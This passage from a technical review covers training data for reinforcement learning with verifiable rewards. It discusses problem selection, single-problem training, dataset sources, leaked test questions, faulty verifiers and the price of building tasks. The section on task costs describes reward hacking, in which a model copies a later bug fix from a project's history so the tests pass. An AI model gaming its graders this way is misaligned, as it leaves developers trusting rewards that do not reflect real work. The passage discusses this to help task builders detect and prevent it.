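| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.8 | 56.3 | 58.2 | 61.4 | 61.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.3 | 52.2 | 54.2 | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.7 | 29.4 | 32.6 | 36.7 | 37.3 |

Selecting problems with LIMR's method lowered scores by 3.5 to 4.7 points compared with training on the full set. Tang and colleagues' method, which selects varied problems of suitable difficulty, came within 0.6 points of the full set on every model and did not need a preliminary training run. They had an interest in showing that rival methods fell short, but that is less of a reason to doubt their results for random selection. With the same number of rollouts, repeating a random fifth of the problems lowered scores by 5 to 8 points. This seems to conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that repeating problems up to 25 times does no harm. They matched the difficulty of their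 samples to the full set, which may explain some of the difference.

Once a set has been narrowed to useful problems, choosing among them matters less. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) trained models on only 28 of LIMR's 1,389 problems. One model averaged 39.2% when the 28 were picked at random and 40.1% when they were picked by the best selection method. Another averaged 56.8% and 58.1%, respectively.

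### Training on a single problem

In one experiment in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, which asks how fast the wind must blow to exert a given pressure on a sail. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem, sampled eight rollouts for each copy, and trained for up to 2,000 steps, or about two million rollouts. The model's score on MATH500, a standard sample of 500 test problems from MATH, rose from 36.0% to 72.8%. Training on 1,209 different problems instead gave a score of 73.6%.

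The model was solving the sail problem almost every time before step 100, yet its average across six mathematics tests rose by another 3.4 points by step 1,540. With a different problem, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000, also after the model had mastered the problem. A problem gives no signal if the model always solves it, but the model still made occasional mistakes because Wang and colleagues included a term in the training objective that rewards varied output. Even at a pass rate of 99%, 128 copies of the problem would give about ten groups per step with both right and wrong answers. Without the term for varied output, the model improved little after step 150.

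The model eventually overfit the sail problem. After about 1,400 training steps, its reasoning on that problem turned into unreadable text in several languages mixed with the correct calculation, but its answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

A serious objection is that much of the improvement came from learning to format answers. Before training, only 60% of the model's MATH500 responses contained the box from which the verifier reads the answer. Wang and colleagues tested this by rewarding any answer the verifier could read, whether right or wrong.

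| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH500 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 | 17.6 |
| One problem, reward for any readable answer | 65.4 | 29.2 |
| One problem, reward for the correct answer | 72.8 | 35.0 |
| 1,209 problems, reward for any readable answer | 65.0 | 28.7 |
| 1,209 problems, reward for correct answers | 73.6 | 35.9 |

Rewarding readable answers produced four-fifths of the MATH500 gain from training on a single problem, and two-thirds of the gain on the six-test average. In another run, Wang and colleagues changed the answer key for the sail problem to 929725, which the model never produced. The model still reached 64.4% on MATH500 because of the term that rewards varied output. The objection applies almost equally to the run with 1,209 problems, so it weakens the claim that a model learns a great deal from one problem, but it doesn't show that the model would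 have learned much more from additional problems.

"Formatting" here includes finishing a response as well as putting the answer in a box. When Wang and colleagues had another model judge the responses and ignore the boxes, the score before training was still only 35.8%, so unboxed correct answers don't fully explain the untrained model's low score. About 40% of its MATH500 responses ended in repetition, which could keep it from reaching a final answer. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in training by imitation, where a 7-billion-parameter model finished only 24% of its responses after one pass through the training data but 89% after 32 passes.

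The remaining gain of 7.4 points on MATH500 seems to reflect better reasoning. The gain also depended on the problem. Training on only the last step of the sail problem, a cube root, did little better on average than rewarding readable answers. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem can also improve results in physics, chemistry and biology. One problem cannot cover much of those subjects, so the training probably drew on knowledge the model already had.

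Training on a single problem helped less when the model had already learned to answer properly. The instruction-tuned version of the same model started at 35.6% on the six-test average and reached 37.1% with one problem and 38.2% with 1,209. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason at length, rose from 37.4% to 44.3% with one problem, 47.9% with 16 and 49.1% with 1,209. Its performance began to fall after about 100 steps of training on one problem, but kept improving with 4 and 16. Variety therefore mattered more for the better-prepared model, although 16 problems still produced most of the gain.

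### Why short and long runs give different answers

Tan and colleagues found that a model could be trained on the same problem 25 times without significant harm, while the largest ScaleRL run had almost stopped improving after using each problem an average of 18 times. The total amount of training can explain this difference, but the number of repeats per problem cannot. Tan and colleagues' whole collection was about the size of Polaris-53K, the ScaleRL problem set. If each of their repetition runs, counting repeats, used no more problems than one pass through that collection, it was comparable in length to the first of the 18 passes in the ScaleRL run.

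Khatri and colleagues saw the pass rate climb steeply during roughly the first pass through the training problems, and left that period out of their fits. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) gives one reason for the fast early improvement. After one pass, its models' scores on a coding test ranged from 7.3% to 73.2%, mostly because some had learned the response format faster than others. By the fifth pass, the models scored similarly to each other in both coding and mathematics.

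Early in training, many problems are still effective, and training on one of them a second or tenth time can help about as much as training on a new one. Much later, few problems are still effective, and a new problem of suitable difficulty could help much more than an old one.

Testing that last step requires long runs that differ only in the number of problems. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists training data among the things that can raise the ceiling, but the ScaleRL experiments cannot confirm this because they never varied the size of the mathematics set. *CUA-Gym* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It trained the same model to operate computer software, using 1,400, 3,000 or 12,000 automatically checked tasks. The runs with more tasks scored higher throughout training on a separate test of computer use, and the 12,000-task run showed no sign of levelling off. The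 paper introduces the task collection it tests, and computer use may need more variety than mathematics. Even so, the experiment suggests that new problems can keep a model improving when repeating a smaller set helps less.

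## Where do the problem sets come from, and how clean are they?

Most open RLVR sets contain few new problems. Their builders take existing collections of competition, textbook and forum problems and remove problems that a program cannot check or a model cannot learn from. Big-Math, the collection Bay and Yearick used in their calculations, is a well-documented example. Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Big-Math* how they reduced 643,374 problems to 251,122.

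### How builders prepare a set

Albalak and colleagues began by combining public collections. About 43% of the problems came from Chinese school exams, 23% from olympiads and similar contests, and 24% from Orca-Math, a set of grade-school problems that a language model wrote. They took most of these problems from NuminaMath, a public collection of about 860,000 problems with worked solutions.

Each source needed different cleaning. They dropped 625 contest problems that relied on figures, which a text-only model could not see. NuminaMath does not list answers separately, so they took each answer from the box in the worked solution and dropped any problem whose solution didn't have exactly one box. This and a first removal of near-copies left 463,426 problems.

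They then looked for problems unsuited to RLVR. The table shows how many each filter matched. Some problems matched several filters, and 233,907 matched at least one.

| Type of problem | Matches |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 117,018 |
| Several parts | 87,984 |
| Proof | 40,509 |
| Near-duplicate of another problem | 27,952 |
| Yes or no | 5,375 |
| True or false | 949 |

Multiple-choice questions are a poor fit because a model can guess the answer. If a model cannot solve a question and picks at random among four options, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts is correct is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%. The group will therefore usually contain both right and wrong answers, which makes the question look like an effective problem even though the training signal is noise.

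Dataset builders can often save a multiple-choice question by removing the options and asking for the value itself. Albalak and colleagues recovered 47,010 questions this way. The change also seems to help training. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on American contest problems with and without the conversion. The model averaged 16.4% on seven mathematics tests with the converted questions and 15.0% with the originals. On olympiad problems, the difference was only 0.6 points.

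Some proof questions can also be converted. "Prove that 7 is the smallest such number" can become "Find the smallest such number", though the verifier then rewards an answer of 7 however the model reached it, including by guessing. Albalak and colleagues discarded proof questions instead.

To find near-duplicates, they used a small model that turns each problem into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts that have similar meanings. Their strict threshold removed problems that differed only in their numbers, but also some that were not really alike. The older collections overlapped heavily, and the filter matched 7,694 of the 12,000 problems from MATH.

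Removing test problems matters because a model trained on a test question can score well on it without getting better at mathematics. Albalak and colleagues deleted any problem whose text matched one of 1,000 test questions from MATH and Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems. The comparison ignored spaces but required everything else to be identical, so a test question with slightly different notation would not be deleted.

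They could not check every answer by hand, so they had two models attempt the problems. Llama-3.1-8B made 64 attempts at each problem, and Llama-3.1-405B made five to eight attempts at each problem in a smaller subset. They kept a problem if either model reached the listed answer at least once. The check took about 31 million rollouts. They skipped four sources that already came with separate answers.

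The check discards sound problems that neither model can solve, which would be the most useful ones for training a stronger model. It also keeps a wrong answer if that answer is a common mistake.

The last step is to filter by pass rate. Pass rates differ between models, so anyone who wants to use the set with a different model has to repeat the attempts with that model. *CircuitLens* (Chen, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) needed 65,912 rollouts to make just four attempts per problem on the set of 17,000 problems that came with DAPO.

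Other selection rules may also depend on the model. Chen and colleagues scored problems by how strongly they activated the parts of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that seemed most important for reasoning. Training on the lowest-scoring tenth beat training on a random tenth by 1.6 to 2.9 points on three of five tests. For the 1.5-billion-parameter version, a different part of the ranking worked best.

### Comparing widely used sets

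The table compares five open sets, using figures from Huang and colleagues. The third column gives the size of any problem source they associate with the set. The last two columns show average scores on seven mathematics tests after training on the set, with known test questions removed.

| Set | Problems | Source it introduced | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | – | 10.8 | 18.6 |
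| DAPO-Math-17k | 17,000 | 5,294 problems | 15.0 | 29.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 40,300 | None listed | 14.7 | 26.1 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 105,000 | None listed | 15.1 | 25.1 |
| DeepMath-103K | 103,000 | 97,025 problems from Stack Exchange | 15.4 | 25.1 |
| Big-Math | 216,000 | 32,227 rewritten multiple-choice questions | – | – |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer websites. The Big-Math version in the table is a later, smaller release than the one Albalak and colleagues described. DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1 seem to consist almost entirely of problems from older collections. DeepScaleR, for instance, includes problems from Omni-MATH.

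The smallest set gave the best result on the 8B model, but the runs were too short to show whether a larger set would help. Each run lasted 500 steps with 128 problems per step, or 64,000 problem visits. The model saw each DAPO problem nearly four times but never saw about 40% of Skywork-OR1.

The ranking also changed with the model. DeepMath-103K scored higher than DAPO-Math-17k on the 1.7B model but more than four points lower on the 8B model. The 1.7B scores were close together, so their ranking could easily change in another run.

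### Tracing 1.45 million problems to 20 sources

Huang and colleagues built a method called ATLAS to trace the problems in such sets to their original sources. They gathered 13 RLVR sets and five older collections that others had drawn on. Because each set presents its problems with different instructions, they inspected 30 to 50 examples from each and reduced the text to questions and answers.

They then computed a hash for every question, a short code that is the same whenever the text is the same. They went through the collections in order of release, recording where each code first appeared and which later sets contained it. For questions without a match, they searched for others with a similar meaning and checked the candidates by hand. If 1% or more remained unexplained, they looked for a missing source, added it and ran the matching again.

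The finished index has 1,450,827 entries. Huang and colleagues traced all but 4,074 of them to 20 sources. The five largest sources, all also part of NuminaMath, account for about 70% of the index. The two largest are the Chinese school exams, with 342,217 problems, and the olympiad collection, with 296,998.

"Original source" is loosely defined here, so the number of independent origins could be higher or lower than 20. Several of the 20 are groups of problems that the researchers could trace only as far as an existing RLVR set, such as the 5,294 from DAPO-Math-17k. The rewritten Big-Math questions count as a separate source, although Albalak and colleagues made them from older questions.

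Counting every new release as new data greatly overstates the supply. Together, the 18 collections list about 3.7 million problems, two and a half times as many as the index contains. Part of the difference comes from including two versions of NuminaMath, but Huang and colleagues also conclude that most RLVR sets are variants of the same few sources. A developer who has exhausted one set may therefore find many of the same problems in the next. Repeating an experiment on a second set also provides weaker confirmation if the two sets share most of their problems. However, DeepMath-103K shows that people can still find large new sources. Huang and colleagues also studied only public mathematics sets, so their results don't show what private companies have.

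Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on 22 groups of problems, most of them from a single source. Training on 21 of the groups raised the model's average score on eight tests from 15.5% to between 19.6% and 21.9%, while training on GSM8K lowered it to 7.6%. Fewer than 2,000 basic arithmetic problems were enough to raise the average to 20.0%, slightly higher than the olympiad collection did. For this small model, much of the gain probably depended little on the content of the problems.

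Huang and colleagues combined such results into a quality score for whole sets, which had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the 8B test scores. But this correlation covers only six sets, and the score partly depends on how much training on the set had already improved the model on MATH500. They also tuned the score's weights by trying many combinations. The score still needs to be tested on sets that weren't used to design it.

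### Leaked test questions and DAPO++

Huang and colleagues looked for leaks by comparing the training sets with 14 mathematics tests and counting pairs that were at least 90% similar in meaning. They found 36,148 leaked items across the collections. The total counts copies in the training data, so a test question that appears in several sets may be counted several times.

Some builders had included collections that others use as tests. Big-Math contains 2,478 problems from Omni-MATH and 2,996 from HARP, a set of American contest problems. Other leaks are harder to spot. One DeepScaleR problem, in which Archimedes and Brahmagupta take turns choosing numbers, is also in MATH500 with slightly different line breaks and formula markup, so a filter that requires identical text would miss it. In another case, the training problem is to find a general formula, and the test question is to find the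 result for one particular number. Huang and colleagues saw many more leaks at around 80% similarity, so the true total is probably higher.

Removing the leaked questions did not lower scores. On Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 24.4% to 26.1% with DeepScaleR and from 29.4% to 29.6% with DAPO-Math-17k. Scores with both sets also rose slightly on the 1.7B model. The leaked questions in these two sets therefore seem to have inflated results very little. Each run made at most a few passes over the questions, which gave the model little opportunity to memorise answers.

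Huang and colleagues then built DAPO++ by replacing the leaked problems in DAPO-Math-17k with Stack Exchange problems that a small model had learned to solve during training. Training on DAPO++ gave the highest average score on both models, with 15.7% on the 1.7B model against 15.0% for the cleaned DAPO set, and 29.6% on the 8B model against 29.3%. But in their separate test of removing leaks, the cleaned DAPO set also scored 29.6% on the 8B model, so this evidence shows no measurable gain from the replacement problems at the larger size. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, DAPO++ scored 55.4% and the cleaned set 54.0%.

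### Test questions in the pretraining text

Cleaning the RLVR set does not help if the model already saw the test questions during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the incomplete questions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after the Qwen model, Qwen completed none of the questions word for word and answered 2% correctly.

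Other researchers had found that RLVR improved Qwen2.5 models' scores on standard tests even when the rewards were random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues suspected that the training was helping the models recall answers. To test this, they wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions from random whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 new expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others.

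RLVR with correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance on these problems, which it could not have memorised. The trained model's average score exceeded the best score the untrained model had reached in 16 attempts. Random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards quickly ruined performance.

However, the new problems also differ from MATH500 in being long decimal calculations, and exact answers were so rare that the researchers gave partial credit for close ones. Random rewards might have failed on these problems because the task was unfamiliar, even if memorised answers had nothing to do with the earlier gains.

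Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Mirage or Method?*. They used reasoning problems about newly defined operations, such as an invented symbol with its own rule. Given part of a question, neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could ever fill in the rest, so there was no sign of memorisation. Yet random rewards raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6% and the instruction-tuned Llama's from 60.4% to 69.2%. Correct rewards raised the scores to 82.4% and 76.0%. On puzzles that both models were bad at, only correct rewards helped. The researchers conclude that the effect of random rewards depends on whether the model can already do the task, which they measure by whether it succeeds at least once in several attempts.

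Their experiment shows that random rewards can help without leaked test questions, but leaks may still have affected results on MATH500, where Qwen had clearly memorised many questions. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more evidence of recall on that benchmark. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with incorrect rewards, it became more certain of the right answers to MATH500 questions but less able to predict the text as a whole. Llama and OLMo, another open model family, did not show this pattern. Yan and colleagues could raise or lower performance on the contaminated questions by adjusting particular neurons. They also saw small gains on LiveMathBench, which they attribute to better formatting or existing ability, so recall may be only part of the explanation even for Qwen.

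The contamination makes some earlier results harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model on a single problem and tested it on MATH500, so remembered answers, as well as better formatting, may have made one problem look as good as a large set. Yan and colleagues found the same pattern of memorisation in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. A model can become better at returning an answer without becoming better at solving new problems, as *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out.

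### Faulty verifiers

Even with clean test questions, training can go wrong if the rewards are inaccurate. A verifier may reject a correct answer, for example because it does not recognise an equivalent form, or accept a wrong one, as when a program passes a weak set of tests. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two error rates into one number:

J = share of correct rollouts accepted − share of wrong rollouts accepted

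A verifier that accepts 90% of correct rollouts and 20% of wrong ones has J = 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. A perfect verifier has J = 1, and one that accepts rollouts at random has J = 0. If J is negative, wrong rollouts are more likely to earn a reward than correct ones.

In GRPO, the average advantage of a correct rollout exceeds that of a wrong one by J ÷ σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. On a problem with a pass rate of 50%, the difference is 2 with a perfect verifier and 1.41 with the verifier in the example. Rad and colleagues use a simplified model of training on one problem, in which the pass rate p changes as follows:

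rate of change of p = η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides whether the model improves or gets worse.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and randomly reversing some of the verifier's decisions. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the test problems. The table shows averages over five runs.

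| J | Wrong rollouts accepted | Correct rollouts rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The result changed direction around J = 0, as predicted. Accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same J, which the formula may explain. At a pass rate of 12.8%, J ÷ σ is about 1.6 when the verifier rejects 70% of correct rollouts and only 0.7 when it accepts 70% of wrong ones. Most rollouts are wrong at this stage, so if the verifier accepts many of them, correct rollouts make up only a small share of those rewarded.

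Rad and colleagues also predict that, as long as J is positive, errors only slow training, and the model eventually reaches the same level as it would without them. Their runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the scores still differed, so this prediction remains untested.

### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key does more damage than random verifier errors because it is wrong in the same way every time. If the key to the pencil problem were 35, the verifier would reject every rollout that ended in 25 and reward every one that contained the subtraction error. J would be negative on that problem, even if the verifier were accurate on average across the set, so more rollouts or passes would only reinforce the mistake.

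Some studies had nevertheless reported that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined one set of supposedly wrong answers, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to DeepScaleR problems. In a sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent expression. Using OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, they removed 16.4% of the set, which left 12,769 problems.

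Training the same Qwen model on this corrected set of wrong answers gave accuracy 8.5% to 10% lower than training on correct answers, which was no better than rewarding any response with a boxed answer. Two of the tests came out after the model, so memorised questions cannot fully explain the results. Accuracy was also 1.5% lower when 10% of the answers were wrong, and more than 3% lower when half were wrong. Five modified versions of GRPO, including DAPO, did not recover the lost accuracy.

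The model earned far higher rewards when trained on the wrong answers than on the right ones, because the wrong answers were mistakes it already tended to make. A developer who watched only the training reward would have thought the run was going well. Wrong answers like these are also the most likely to pass Big-Math's check, which accepts a listed answer if a model reproduces it.

Human-written answer keys can be just as unreliable. Zhu and Kang took 600 items from BIRD, a widely used set for training models to turn questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. They corrected the errors by hand, then trained five models of 32 billion to 685 billion parameters on both the original and corrected versions. Using the corrected version raised accuracy by 5.7% to 12.1% without adding any problems.

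## What does it cost to build hard problems with checkable answers?

A developer can filter existing mathematics problems into a training set for a few dollars each. A new task for a leading commercial model usually costs hundreds or thousands of dollars, mostly because an expert has to design it and someone has to make sure the model can't cheat. The largest AI companies can afford these prices. People who build and buy the tasks say it is harder to make many of them without lowering their quality.

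### The bill for DeepMath-103K

*DeepMath-103K* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that building its dataset, which draws mostly on Stack Exchange, took $138,000 in fees for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 127,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H20 chips. That is about $1.34 and 1.2 GPU-hours for each of the 103,000 problems. If a GPU-hour cost $2, a round figure chosen for illustration, the total would be about $392,000, or just under $4 per problem.

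He and colleagues do not split these totals by step, but their method shows what each step used:

| Step | Work done | Main resource |
|---|---|---|
| Remove test questions | Compare each question with the five most similar test questions | Llama-3.3-70B |
| Rate difficulty | Rate each problem six times and keep those averaging level 5 or higher | GPT-4o |
| Rewrite | Discard questions without a checkable answer and turn forum posts into clear questions | GPT-4o |
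| Check answers | Solve each problem three times and keep it only if all the answers agree | DeepSeek-R1 |

The $138,000 therefore paid for rating, sorting and rewriting. Running Llama and R1 presumably used most of the GPU-hours, since the first step alone could require up to 14 million comparisons.

The process began with 2.87 million questions and kept 95,000, or about one in 30. He et al. then added 8,000 easier problems from an existing set. The GPT-4o fees come to less than five cents per starting question, which means much of the cost of a finished problem comes from examining questions that were rejected.

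All of this money went to finding and checking problems that other people had already written. As with Big-Math, the answer check also limits how hard the problems can be. R1 had to reach the same answer in all three attempts, so a developer training a model at least as strong as R1 would probably get few effective problems.

Agreement between solutions also doesn't guarantee that a question is sound. The sample problem in the paper states that a vector field is undefined at (0, 1), but the formula's denominator is zero at (1, 0). All three R1 solutions still gave the listed answer. In the finished set, He and colleagues also found some true-or-false and multiple-choice questions, which a model could get right by guessing.

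Hand-built programs that generate problems may be cheaper still. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) describes its collection of 400 such programs as "substantially more cost-efficient" than DeepMath-103K.

### What companies pay for new tasks

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at start-ups that build training environments, at leading AI companies and at newer labs. They published the results in early 2026 in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group. Few prices for building such environments are public, so most of the figures below come from people who spoke anonymously, and some come from only one person.

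| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| Typical task | $200 to $2,000 |
| Especially complex software task | $20,000, but rarely |
| Working replica of a website | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The $20,000 price for a website replica comes from Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. They report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these replicas to train its ChatGPT Agent to use websites. At that price, 300 replicas would cost $6 million. A company can reuse a replica to train later models without paying for it again.

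A task in this market consists of an instruction and a program or model that grades the result. For instance, a task in a replica of Excel might be to build a table of revenue by region, with a grader that compares the result with a reference solution. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, so building it may add little to the cost of each one. At 300 tasks per replica, a $20,000 website adds $67 per task and a $300,000 copy of Slack adds $1,000. Coding environments more often contain a single task each, because setting up a copy of a program's source code is relatively cheap.

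At $200 to $2,000 each, 10,000 tasks would cost $2 million to $20 million. If those are non-exclusive prices, exclusive rights would raise the total to between $8 million and $100 million. Interviewees generally described smaller contracts. One researcher had seen deals of $300,000 to $500,000, enough for 150 to 2,500 tasks, while a founder said contracts often reach seven figures per quarter.

These tasks cost roughly 50 to 500 times as much as a DeepMath-103K problem, but they are also much larger: a software task may involve a whole codebase and hours of skilled work, while a mathematics problem needs only a question and an answer. Interviewees said mathematics tasks were relatively easy to produce, and one thought demand for them might be shrinking. The high prices therefore mainly reflect coding and office work, and are weak evidence of what a new olympiad problem would cost.

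### Cheaper tasks from existing code

Developers can also filter software tasks out of existing material. Kourabi and Patel describe how the builders of SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks, filtered about 450,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The builders kept changes that had been accepted, described the problem well enough and came with tests. They used a language model to work out how to install each program, then ran the tests before and after the change. They kept the task only if at least one test failed before the change and every test passed after it.

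This left 21,336 tasks, or just under 5%. DeepSeek used a similar number, 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub, to train its V3.2 model. Buying that many at the prices in the interviews would have cost between $5 million and $49 million.

Kourabi and Patel expect the leading companies to use automated methods like this one, but they infer this from public research and do not report seeing it. They also believe that buyers are acquiring failed start-ups for their private code, which is valuable for the same purpose. This suggests that good raw material is becoming scarce enough that companies will pay for it, even when processing it is cheap.

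### Why a good task takes so much work

Much of the cost is expert time. According to Kourabi and Patel, contractors such as doctors, lawyers and finance professionals design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify how to reward the model. Some also grade the model's work. *The AI Training Rate Card*, a December 2026 survey of job advertisements by AITraining.jobs, found that typical hourly pay for experts in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. At $300 an hour, $2,000 buys less than seven hours of work, even before the platform takes a margin.

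Reward hacking adds to the work after the expert has written the task. In a coding task, the model may be able to search the project's history for a later version where the bug is fixed, and copy the fix. The tests then pass, and training rewards the model for looking up the answer instead of working it out. The builder has to block that route, run a model on the task again and check for others. One founder told Barber and Denain that this takes "many many iterations". Reward hacking remained the interviewees' main concern about quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

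A grader that is impossible to cheat can also miss part of what the developer wants. Many programs may pass the same tests, and some will be much easier to maintain than others. Grading maintainability takes either more elaborate tests or a judgement about the quality of the design.

The task must also have a suitable pass rate. Several interviewees wanted a minimum of about 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. If every rollout fails, the task may be too hard for the model, or a mistake may have made it impossible. One way to find out is to have a second expert solve it without seeing the answer, which means paying for expert time twice.

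Even the rollout test can reject tasks that the model is able to solve. If a model's true pass rate on a task is 2%, the chance that all 64 rollouts fail is 0.98^64, or about 27%, so a buyer who required at least one success would reject more than a quarter of such tasks. Running 128 rollouts lowers the figure to about 8% but doubles the cost of the test.

A developer might still accept a few tasks with a 0% pass rate, because the model may become able to learn from them later in training. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. By that standard, a task is worth its price only while the model goes from solving it rarely to solving it fairly regularly, so the developer has to keep buying harder tasks. Replicas of websites and office software hold their value better because their owner can write new tasks for them.

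### Does expensive compute justify expensive tasks?

Mechanize, which sells training environments, argues that developers should pay more for each task. In Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, the company's founders estimate the compute that a developer would soon use on one task:

- A rollout of 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens, costs $7.50.
- A group of 64 rollouts costs $480.
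- Using the task in five training runs brings the total to $2,400.

They reason that if running a task costs a developer $2,400, it would be unwise to save money by buying a poor task for $100. They also predicted in August 2025 that companies would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. The usual range in the interviews, which took place roughly halfway through that period, was still somewhat lower, at $200 to $2,000.

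The $2,400 is a forecast, and each part of it is uncertain. In the founders' experience, tasks at the time produced rollouts of about 100,000 tokens, which would make the total about $480. They assumed that the length would grow fivefold in a year, to 500,000 tokens. The price per token is what xAI charged for Grok 4. Erdil and colleagues use it because a company could sell the same computing power instead of training with it, but the direct cost of running the chips is probably lower. They also say that DeepSeek-R1's training used groups of 64 rollouts, whereas DeepSeek's paper gives 16 for R1-Zero. With 16 rollouts, the same calculation gives $600.

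Even if the estimate is right, it does not follow that the expensive task is the better buy. That depends on how much the extra money improves quality, and on how soon the developer notices a bad task. Suppose that half of all $200 tasks are usable, compared with nine in ten $1,000 tasks. These numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works:

| Compute used | Cost per usable task, bought at $200 | Cost per usable task, bought at $1,000 |
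|---|---|---|
| $100 on every task | $600 | $1,222 |
| $2,400 on every task | $5,200 | $3,778 |
| $2,400 on usable tasks, $480 on the rest | $3,280 | $3,564 |

When compute is cheap, the cheap tasks are better value. When compute costs $2,400 per task, the expensive tasks are much better value, as Erdil and colleagues argue. But in the last row, the developer drops each bad task after its first group of 64 rollouts, and the cheap tasks are again slightly better value.

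Developers can drop bad tasks early only if they can detect them. An impossible task is easy to detect because every rollout fails, but a task that the model can cheat on may have a normal pass rate, so the developer keeps training on it and teaches the model to cheat. In experiments with faulty verifiers on Python problems, accepting wrong answers did more damage than rejecting right ones. The case for paying more for tasks is therefore strongest where cheating is possible and hard to spot, as in long software tasks. It is weaker for mathematics problems with a single numerical answer. Training on He and colleagues' inexpensive problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the 2025 AIME from 5.4% to 17.5%, although that was a small model with a lot left to learn.

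A month earlier, Mechanize's founders had made a broader argument about quality in *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025). They argued that labelling by low-paid workers was good enough for early chatbots, but that models now need to learn whole jobs. To replace an infrastructure engineer, for example, a model must build systems that survive failures, resist attacks and cope with growing demand, and a few simple tests cannot check all of that. They conclude that specialists should work on environments full-time for months, because occasional contractors never learn enough about the job they are trying to represent.

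This argument also describes what their company offers, and the market has not clearly shifted toward it. Kourabi and Patel found that contractors, some of them part-time, still supplied much of the expert work in January 2026. Large automated collections of coding tasks also remained in use. The argument may hold for the longest and most realistic tasks but not for most of the tasks companies train on.

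### Is money the constraint?

The largest known budget for environments is small compared with spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Whether it did so is not public. At the prices in the interviews, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, far more than the 24,667 that DeepSeek took from GitHub.

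Anthropic's compute spending has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Sacra, an investment research firm, gives $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026. The $1 billion under discussion would be about 5% of that nine-month total.

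But this comparison makes tasks look cheaper than they are, because Anthropic's total includes the cost of serving its customers. A fairer comparison would use only the compute for reinforcement learning, but Anthropic does not publish that figure. Mechanize estimates that training on 500,000 tasks would take $1.2 billion of compute. The tasks would cost nearly as much as the compute at $2,000 each, and a twelfth as much at $200 each.

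One founder called maintaining quality while scaling "the number one bottleneck", and the interviewees did not describe price as the main obstacle. Finding experts was easier than managing them and checking their work. A researcher at a newer lab that buys tasks worried about contractors who quietly use language models to write them, and about how to make sure that anybody has verified the results. Another founder said that the company could earn more if it could produce more tasks at the required standard.

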